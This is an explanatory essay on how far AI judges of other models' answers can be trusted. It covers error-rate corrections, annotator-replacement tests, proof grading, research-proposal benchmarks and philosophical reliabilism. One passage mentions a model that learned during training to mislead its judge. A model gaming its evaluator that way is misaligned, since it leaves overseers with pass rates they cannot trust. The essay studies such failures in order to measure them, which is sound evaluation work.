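observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

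In the example above, the judge passed 897 of 1,000 answers. The formula gives (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.147 / 0.21 = 0.70, which is the true rate.

An uncorrected pass rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above that. For the judge in the example, this point is 95%, so the judge would overstate the pass rate of almost any system. It would also understate improvements, because its verdicts depend so weakly on correctness. If the true rate rose by 10 percentage points, the observed rate would rise by only 2.1.

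*Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges that review AI agents handling transactions, argues that developers should correct the quality they report for the judge's measured miss rate, instead of just mentioning that rate.

### When the correction fails

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose an evaluator estimates the specificity of 0.25 from 100 incorrect answers that people have labelled. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.165 to 0.335. Even if the other numbers are exact, the corrected rate could be from 50% to 79%.

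Better judges need fewer labels, but perhaps not as few as Lee and colleagues' main example implies. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they report that about 200 labelled answers give a confidence interval less than 0.1 wide when the observed rate is 0.3. But at that observed rate the corrected rate is exactly zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. At an observed rate of 0.5, their formula gives an interval about 0.21 wide with the same 200 labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. In their test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, the average interval width ranged from 0.18 to 0.27.

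The labels might be more useful without the judge. If people marked 200 randomly chosen answers and the evaluator reported the share that were correct, the interval in the second example would be about 0.13 wide. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than using the labels alone. A judge that is equally good with correct and incorrect answers must get more than about 85% of each right. Just above that level, it does better only when the true share of correct answers is near one half, but a judge that gets 90% right does better at any true share from about 17% to 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini qualified on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

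The correction still works if the base rate changes, for example because a new model makes fewer mistakes, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where they didn't. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and in its raw verdicts Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

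Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but left an interval more than 100 points wide. The PPI++ method did better. It starts with the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts that share using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model they compare, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between the models.

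A judge can also change over time. At MagicSchool, a vendor's update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, although the product had not become less accurate. Error rates measured the day before would have been useless for correcting the new verdicts. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which suggests that the judge's error rates have shifted. The lenient judge in the worked example should pass at least 75% of answers even if every answer is wrong, so any lower pass rate gives a negative "true rate".

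### When a judge may replace a person

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires an answer key. When people's judgment is the only standard, an evaluator can ask whether a model does the job as well as one more person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this question into a statistical test. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

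The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the other people's labels. The model's score is the share of items on which it wins or ties, and the person's score is the share on which the person wins or ties. The model beats that person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of using a model, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The evaluator repeats this for each person, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

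The results in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* varied widely between tasks. With plain prompts, none of six models passed on MT-Bench or on a set of news summaries, while most passed on restaurant reviews. When describing photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. A pass also means less if the people in the comparison are poor at the task, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well those people agree with one another.

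This test can also mislead when errors are rare. Suppose three experts label 100 answers, agree on every one and reject seven. A judge that passes everything ties with each expert on 93 answers and loses on seven. The judge therefore does at least as well as the expert on a 0.93 share of the answers, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on a 1.00 share. The gap of 0.07 is well within the margin of 0.2, so the judge passes the test without catching any errors. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for labels this unbalanced.

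*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor test that this judge would fail. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much the chance-corrected agreement changes over many random samples. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the experts agree perfectly, a tenth of their disagreement is zero, so a judge that misses the seven errors fails. The new test also works when different people label different items, as is common in large projects.

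Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models matched a typical annotator in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The higher figure may be too high if the researchers chose the best prompts using the same results.

### The reliability of one particular verdict

All these methods describe a judge's average performance, but some verdicts are more reliable than others. One way to find the more reliable ones is to ask the judge how confident it is, but judges don't always report the number requested. In the clinical study, many gave a high number with a verdict of "safe", even though the prompt had asked for the probability that the action was unsafe.

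Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk from the behaviour of a panel of judges, without an answer key. Their score combines three warning signs. The first is a panel whose average probability is close to 50–50. Another is a judge whose probabilities don't fit what the other judges' responses would predict. The last is a large change in the probabilities when the researchers swap the two answers or reword the rubric. The method ranks each sign against other items, from 0 for the least worrying to 1 for the most, and combines the ranks:

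risk = 1 − ((1 − uncertainty) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − instability))^(1/3)

In one case, three of five judges chose the wrong answer. The ranks were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk score of 0.79. In another case, the whole panel chose the answer that the human voter had rejected. A vote count alone would not have raised concern, but the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and its risk score was 0.97.

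Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. Among the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong. A simpler ranking, based only on how far the panel's average probability was from 50–50, achieved much of this gain, with an error rate of 17.4%. The risk score had a clearer advantage on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, because disagreement is little help in identifying which of those verdicts are wrong.

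The score ranks verdicts by risk but doesn't give the probability that any of them is correct. Half of a panel's verdicts will fall in the lower-risk half however bad the panel is. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, 24% of the lower-risk verdicts were still wrong. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct, particularly when judges share a bias, because they may then all be confidently and consistently wrong. Someone still has to check a sample of low-risk verdicts by hand to find out how often they are right on a new task.

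## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Measuring a judge's error rates takes labelled cases, and those are scarcest on hard tasks, where the model may not be able to find the answers itself. One argument gives a reason to expect useful verdicts even there:

1. On some tasks, checking a proposed answer takes less skill than producing a correct one.
2. A model may have enough skill for checking but too little for producing.
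3. So, on those tasks, a model's failure to produce correct answers doesn't show that its verdicts are unreliable.

The conclusion removes an objection to relying on a judge, but doesn't show that any particular judge is good. Whether it holds depends on the task.

### Four tasks

To solve a Sudoku puzzle, a person completes a partly filled 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. To check a completed grid, a person confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains all nine digits and that none of the original digits has changed. Someone who can't solve hard puzzles can still do this, because each step is small and needs no insight. But a completed grid doesn't show that the puzzle has only one solution. To establish that, a checker has to do much the same search as a solver.

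Checking a long proof takes some mathematical understanding at each step, and a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. If a judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently from step to step, it will reject about 39% of sound 50-step proofs (1 − 0.99^50). A more tolerant judge would reject fewer sound proofs but would be more likely to accept a proof with one false step.

Small errors add up in the same way in finance and law. In *VADE* (2026), a judge with a reference analysis in its prompt marked answers item by item, and an answer passed only if every item passed. The judge agreed with expert reviewers on 96.7% of 632 items but on only 81.7% of the 60 whole answers, because disagreements about 21 items changed 11 verdicts.

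Without a source, checking a factual claim is almost as hard as producing it. Suppose a judge has to check the claim that two countries signed a treaty in 1842. If it has learned the date, it could have produced the answer itself. If it hasn't, the claim doesn't give it much to check. It might rule out 1842 because one of the countries didn't exist then, but it can't tell whether the right year is 1843. With a copy of the treaty, it would only have to compare the two dates.

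A language model can write a plausible research proposal in seconds, but judging whether the proposal is worth pursuing requires predicting how the research would turn out. A model's fluency in writing proposals is therefore little evidence that it can judge them well.

### Judging with and without an answer key

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves, without an answer key. The researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, most of them about business and finance and the rest about maths and reasoning. Three analysts marked each answer using a human-written reference. Because five of the six models also served as judges, the researchers knew whether each judge had answered a given question correctly.

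In one of the tests, the judges compared pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The table shows kappa, the chance-corrected agreement with the analysts, for the three best judges.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
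| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges still did better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. Their kappa was 0.22 to 0.28, with margins of error of 0.10 to 0.15, so the result is unlikely to be luck. This is some evidence that a model can judge answers to questions it can't answer itself, but the effect is small and has other possible explanations. A model that failed a question once might have answered it correctly on another attempt. The two answers in a pair also came from different models, so a judge could sometimes have picked the right one because it was better written.

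Giving the judges a human reference on the same questions raised kappa to between 0.65 and 0.80. The judges had lacked the solution, and the answers weren't especially hard to tell apart once they had it.

Using its own answer as the reference helped a judge only when that answer was correct. When it was wrong, kappa tended to fall, although the drops are within the margins of error. The judge can't determine whether its answer is correct. Wrong reference answers had already affected MT-Bench, whose 40 references for maths and reasoning came from GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3.

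A reference answer doesn't have to be written by a person, as long as it is correct. One study compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.50 with a reference taken from a different question and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that someone had edited to make it wrong, mainly because judges rejected correct answers. An evaluator can therefore have a model draft the references and a person verify them, which is usually less work than writing them.

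Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with good references beats a stronger judge with references it wrote itself. Their results support this for single answers, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. On pairs of answers, GPT-4o did better, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The best of the simpler programs that pick whichever answer looks more like the reference reached a kappa of 0.38 on the pairs, while the judges with human references ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. Recognising that two differently worded answers agree evidently takes some understanding.

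All these judges date from 2024. The *JudgeBench* results show that newer models recognise correct answers much more often. But newer models can also answer more of the questions themselves, so their better verdicts aren't evidence that the gap has widened.

### Grading proofs

A proof is a harder test, because the judge has to follow an argument instead of comparing a final answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They matched the errors to the marking scheme, so that each would lose the solution a certain number of points. Two experts then graded the 48 altered solutions from 0 to 7.

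The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The experts' weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, was 0.76. A difference of one point counts 1/49 as much as a difference of seven. The experts gave identical grades 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

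Fourteen models graded the same solutions. When the prompt included a reference solution and the marking scheme, all of them scored below 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education. When it included neither, the best model scored 0.53. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did better without the reference solution, apparently because they couldn't follow it.

Three of the four judges with detailed results were too lenient. Even with the reference and the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave grades that were 1.4 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most accurate, gave grades 0.6 points too low. The planted errors may be harder to spot than a student's, because the text around them comes from a correct solution. The test covers only six problems, and none of the four judges was a leading model by late 2026.

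A judge can find the flaw in an answer and still get a low weighted kappa because it disagrees about how many points to deduct. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports this pattern in the grading of students' proofs. Graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same rating for solution quality 87% of the time, while a model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time. When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error, but when the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real error and treated it as more serious than they did.

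The model also sometimes gave a lower rating because the student's approach differed from the instructor's. Numerical answers don't carry this risk, because if the right answer is $280, every other total is wrong. A theorem can have many valid proofs, so even a correct reference can mislead a judge that treats it as the only valid proof.

Flawed marking schemes can also mislead AI judges. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), three leading models graded proofs from the 2026 Olympiad. Most of the marking schemes needed substantial revision first, and small wording problems still misled the models and caused much of their disagreement with people. The researchers reviewed every solution by hand.

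Some of the weakness comes from how evaluators use the models. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair the defended grades were, rating the promising ones more often. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings, this raised weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek. Choosing a grade means producing an answer, and the method replaces much of that work with checking proposed grades. However, it needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used on a proof of a new theorem.

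### What a proof checker settles

Checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding it when the proof is written in a language that a machine can check. The best known is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel has no mathematical insight, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. It can still check proofs that the best mathematicians failed to find.

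The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes the announcement of a Lean proof made with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely related to the distribution of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

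Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, contains a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. In this version, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of this statement, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the library.

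Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what Riemann meant. Suppose someone defined zeta by the series that textbooks start with, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + .... This series converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and Mathlib assigns the value 0 to infinite sums that don't converge. Every number with a real part of 1 or less would count as a zero, so a short, valid Lean proof could "disprove" the hypothesis. Somebody had to notice this problem for Mathlib's actual definition to avoid it.

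For the Riemann hypothesis, checking that the formal statement matches the original takes little judgement, because the statement fits on one line and many people can compare the two. It takes more when a theorem depends on new definitions, or when a model wrote the formal statement as well as the proof. A reader should also confirm that the proof doesn't add axioms of its own, and Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

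A test can show whether a program behaves in a particular way, but not whether it should. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, counts a repair as correct if it passes a set of tests. According to a page on the benchmark that the research group Epoch AI published in September, OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct repairs. This can happen if, for example, a test requires an exact error message that the bug report never specified. So when a model judge approves a program that fails its tests, the judge may be right.

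### Research proposals as the hard case

No program can check a research proposal, and there is no answer key, so Baig and colleagues based the labels in their benchmark, TASTE, on researchers' opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

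Four researchers scored each group of three proposals. They worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores. Each label in the benchmark comes from a single researcher who, after discussion, reported strong confidence about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten of the benchmark's 92 proposal pairs. Without that limit, there would have been 166 pairs, and one proposal would have appeared in 40 of them.

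To estimate how well another researcher would do, the team used scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. For each proposal, it drew one of their scores at random, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. This gave the figure of 77%, based on 85 pairs and excluding ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement.

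The model that matched 60% of the labels was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of 19, and the worst matched about 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for a score of 60% is about ten points:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10

Fable 5 is therefore probably worse than the researchers at this task, but only just distinguishable from guessing. Even that small difference may be luck, since if 19 models all guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy also rose with reasoning effort, which luck alone would not be expected to produce. It went from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% over the same range when the model scored proposals one at a time.

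Part of the models' failure comes from applying the wrong standard. Researchers and models had the same rubric, with an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. But on pairs written for the same question, the models' justifications suggested that the question drove 42% of their choices. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions and 60% overall, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

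In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with three newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and the other two near it. With so few pairs, guessing may still produce a score somewhat below 50%, but the rerun gives no sign that models are getting better at judging proposals as they get better at mathematics or programming.

### When experts disagree

A TASTE score measures agreement with researchers. Whether it also measures correctness depends on why researchers disagree with each other. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 32% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, both found the text confusing, or one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or better information could settle most of these disagreements.

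In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. These questions have right answers, but finding them would require doing the research.

If every pair does contain a better proposal, the agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how often the labels are right. If each researcher picks the better proposal with probability p and their errors are independent, two researchers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives a p of about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. But researchers in the same small field probably share some mistaken assumptions. Shared errors raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, so p could be lower than 0.87, and even a unanimous label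 could be wrong.

In 21% of cases, the researchers disagreed about how much weight to give a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. More evidence wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because two people can accept the same facts and still rank the proposals differently. The calculation above doesn't apply to these pairs of proposals, since neither is better until someone chooses the weights.

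An evaluator can choose the criteria in advance. If the criterion is which project is more likely to produce a result within four months, a verdict can be right or wrong, though it no longer establishes which project is better overall. The evaluator can also ask the judge to predict how experts would divide. If the judge predicts that 60% would choose the first project, the evaluator can check this by asking enough experts, even if they never agree on which project is better.

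## Is a good track record enough to justify reliance?

Suppose a judge has matched the answer key on 90% of several thousand test cases, and it now passes an answer that nobody has checked. Someone who relies on the verdict is probably using an argument like this:

1. The judge's verdicts were usually right on the tested cases.
2. The new case is like the tested cases in every way that affects the judge's accuracy.
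3. So the new verdict is probably right, and the user may rely on it.

Critics can dispute both premises. Philosophers also disagree about whether the user must know that the premises are true or whether their truth is enough.

### Fallible labels

A judge's agreement with an answer key can differ from its accuracy, because the people who wrote the key may have made mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the judge agrees with 90% of them. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors, its true accuracy is about 94%, because it is usually right where the label is wrong. If the judge repeats all of the labellers' mistakes, its accuracy is only 85%. The agreement figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a model trained on human writing may well have learned some human mistakes.

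The best reply is to use labels that don't depend on opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can check an expert's record in a field the novice doesn't understand. He answers that some claims become easier to check with time. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a customer who can't review a program can later see whether it crashes.

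Goldman adds that lucky guesses can't explain a good record when each question has many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will help a patient. Most verdicts have only two possible values, so ruling out luck takes a longer record. A judge that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten such verdicts right in a row. For research proposals and essays, a decisive outcome may come years later or never, so the evaluator can only compare the verdicts with people's opinions.

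### Cases unlike the tested ones

Every verdict belongs to many classes, and the judge's accuracy may differ between them. A verdict on an olympiad proof is also a verdict on mathematics and on a long text. Philosophers use the name "generality problem" for the question of which class counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of someone who sees a maple tree through a window on a sunny afternoon and believes it is there. The process behind that belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple in good light, and each has its own error rate.

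Whether a track record justifies reliance can depend on which cases are counted. Suppose a judge is right on 855 of 900 easy test cases and 45 of 100 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but on hard cases it is less accurate than a coin toss. Real judges' accuracy also varies between tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did far better on JudgeBench than on *Tampered ML*.

To solve this problem, the philosopher James Beebe proposes using the broadest class that can't be divided into parts with different error rates. Critics reply that several classes may meet this test, or that the class may shrink until it contains only the case in question, making its "reliability" either 0 or 100%. Evaluators face a practical version of this problem because narrow classes contain few labelled cases. If a judge got nine out of ten very similar cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy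 runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Goldman's reply is less demanding. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. Likewise, a user doesn't need to identify the exact class, as long as nothing relevant seems to have changed. But Henry's evidence is about shots like the ones he saw. He can see when Geraldine shoots from a different distance, while a user of AI judges often can't tell when a comparable change has happened.

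A face-recognition program that was accurate on uncovered faces may fail on people in surgical masks. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, suggests that when such a change is visible, users should suspend their trust in the program until the old conditions return or someone extends the method to masked faces. The same policy suits an AI judge whose vendor has just updated the model, as happened at MagicSchool.

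### Answers made to pass

A judge's track record is also less reliable as a guide when someone has selected the answers for their ability to pass. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. A model answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 500 of them right and has a 1% chance of getting each of the others right on any attempt. With one attempt per question, the judge passes about 504 answers, of which 90% are correct. Now suppose the developer discards every rejected answer and has the model try again until the judge passes one. If the judge's errors are independent between attempts, every question ends up with an approved answer, but only 54% of those answers are correct. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but retrying gives wrong answers to the hard questions many more chances to pass.

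Training a model against a judge can also change the judge's error rates. In the school maths run, the model learned to mislead the judge, which the judge's track record on ordinary answers would not have predicted.

An evaluator can respond by measuring the judge on answers that have been through the same selection or training as the new one. This restores the second premise, but the evaluator has to repeat the test as training continues and compare the judge's verdicts with a standard that played no part in the training, such as human checks or running the code.

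### Reliability and reasons

The users discussed so far know the judge's record. According to reliabilism, a belief can be justified without such knowledge. In the best-known version of the theory, which Goldman gave in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce mostly true beliefs. The required share is vague, but it is well above half and can be less than 100%. So if a judge is reliable on answers of a certain kind, a user who believes its verdict on one of them is justified, even if the user knows nothing about its error rate.

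Opponents, called internalists, hold that a person needs reasons or evidence that they can grasp. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a stock example against this view. A chicken-sexer can tell male chicks from female ones very accurately but can't say how. Many philosophers find it plausible that she still knows the sex of each chick.

Laurence BonJour's 1980 example counts against reliabilism. In it, a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence either way about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, but BonJour argues that it isn't justified, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

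A user who gets the bare verdict "correct" from an unknown judge is in a similar position. If BonJour is right, the user isn't justified in believing the verdict, even if the judge happens to be excellent. The user may even be worse off than Norman, who has no evidence either way, because someone who knows that some judges approve almost everything has a reason to distrust an unfamiliar one. Under Goldman's theory, such a reason can undermine justification, since a belief isn't justified if another reliable process available to the person, such as considering the scientific evidence, would have led them to give it up.

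In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, surgeons operating on Mr. Truetemp for another reason implant an accurate thermometer in his head without his knowledge. It automatically gives him true beliefs about the temperature. Lehrer's case differs from BonJour's because whoever built the device presumably has evidence that it works. This difference matters for AI judges, since a user of a commercial product may be in Mr. Truetemp's situation if the developer has tested the judge but not published the results. For an internalist, test results that the user has never seen give the user no reason to believe the verdict.

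Both examples suggest that a person needs some reason to trust a source but doesn't need to understand how it works. If Truetemp compared his hunches with an ordinary thermometer for a month and they matched, he would have good grounds to trust them and would still know nothing about the implant. A wiring diagram would help him less, since the implant might be faulty. He needs the separate thermometer because he can't check his hunches against themselves, and a similar problem arises when a model judges its own answers. For someone using an AI judge, published error rates on similar cases can serve the same purpose as the month of comparisons.

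In 1988 Goldman distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief has strong justification if the process behind it is actually reliable, and weak justification if the person's community regards the process as reliable and the person has no reason to disagree. Truetemp has only the strong kind. A teacher has only the weak kind if the school district recommends a judge that in fact passes most wrong answers, and the teacher relies on it. The teacher is not to blame for the unreliable marks that result.

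### Opaque computation

Internalists might look for reasons to trust a verdict in how the judge computed it, but the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that this is impossible for much of modern computing. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them.

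*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, which a person must be able to access and survey (check in a finite time). Someone who understands a computer's circuits could do this for a program that prints "hello world". A language model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) performs roughly 54 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. If the model is open, researchers can access every step, but checking them at one per second would take about 1,700 years.

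Even a person with unlimited patience might not find a justification for the verdict by checking every step of the neural network's computation. Each line of a Lean proof follows from earlier lines, so checking them all establishes the theorem. But a multiplication in the middle of a neural network isn't a reason for anything, and confirming that the computer did it correctly doesn't show that the verdict is right.

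Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher can be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation without surveying its every step. Otherwise, scientists couldn't justifiably believe most of their simulations. Unlike ordinary reliabilists, Durán and Formanek require a researcher who calls a method reliable to give reasons. They name four sources of such reasons, counting verification and validation as one. The table adds a counterpart for AI judges.

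| Source of reliability | For a simulation | For an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves its equations correctly | The software sends the right prompt and records the verdict correctly |
| Validation | Results match measurements | Verdicts match an answer key |
| Robustness | Differently built models give the same result | Differently built judges give the same verdict |
| History | Earlier uses of the techniques succeeded or failed | Earlier uses of the model and prompt succeeded or failed |
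| Expert knowledge | Experts choose the assumptions and know what range to expect | Experts write the rubric and inspect the verdicts |

The account gives less support for relying on judges than on simulations. Verification can establish a good deal about a climate model because the model implements known equations, but a judge implements no theory of correctness, so verification covers only the software around it. Robustness is also harder to achieve with judges. Durán and Formanek cite two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy whose predictions of when it would peak agreed closely, although their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5 to 10%. Judges trained on much the same text are less varied, and they often miss the same errors, as the 14 judges in the Singapore study did. The case for relying on a judge therefore rests mostly on validation and history,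 which together make up its track record.

Durán and Formanek also admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. The methods that show a simulation to be reliable must themselves be reliable, and so must the methods used to check those.

### Objections to computational reliabilism

Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, and that well-structured software lets people find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering involves deliberately hiding details from programmers. Even if Newman is right about ordinary software, his remedy is hard to apply to a neural network, because no programmer divided its work into parts with known functions.

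Humphreys objects that counting errors isn't enough, because a single outrageous error can destroy an algorithm's claim to be reliable even if its error rate hardly changes. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved.

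Durán replies that users should find out why such an error happened before they abandon the algorithm. One of his tests is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error returns, it is probably systematic, and the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or incomplete. If it doesn't, it may have been bad luck. This test works poorly for AI judges, because at temperature 0 nearly every error returns, and at higher temperatures an error caused by a bias may disappear on the second run.

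Part of Humphreys' objection seems to be about action more than belief. Suppose each right verdict saves a clinic $10 and each wrong one costs it $50,000. A judge that errs once in 1,000 cases loses the clinic about $40 per verdict on average. The clinic can justifiably believe that any given verdict is right and still have good reason not to act on it without checking.

Accuracy can also come from the wrong source. In 2016, two researchers reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that this figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, with no connection to any theory of crime. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he uses the example against the view that justification comes from seeing inside an algorithm. He says that view would justify believing that a suspect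 is a criminal. This seems unfair, because looking at what the network measured, such as the curve of the mouth, is a good way to see that something is wrong. The example also shows how far computational reliabilism has moved from simply trusting a track record, since it rejects this one because it lacks a scientific explanation.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) objects that a source can be accurate on average without giving any sign of where its accuracy ends. It argues that a system must also communicate its limits, let users inspect and contest its output, and treat users' own knowledge as legitimate. Average accuracy can't meet these requirements, because they apply to how the system delivers each output to its user. Meeting them doesn't remove the need for measurement, since a judge's flagged doubts give a user little to go on until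 someone has checked whether the flagged verdicts are wrong more often than the others.

### Choosing between judges that disagree

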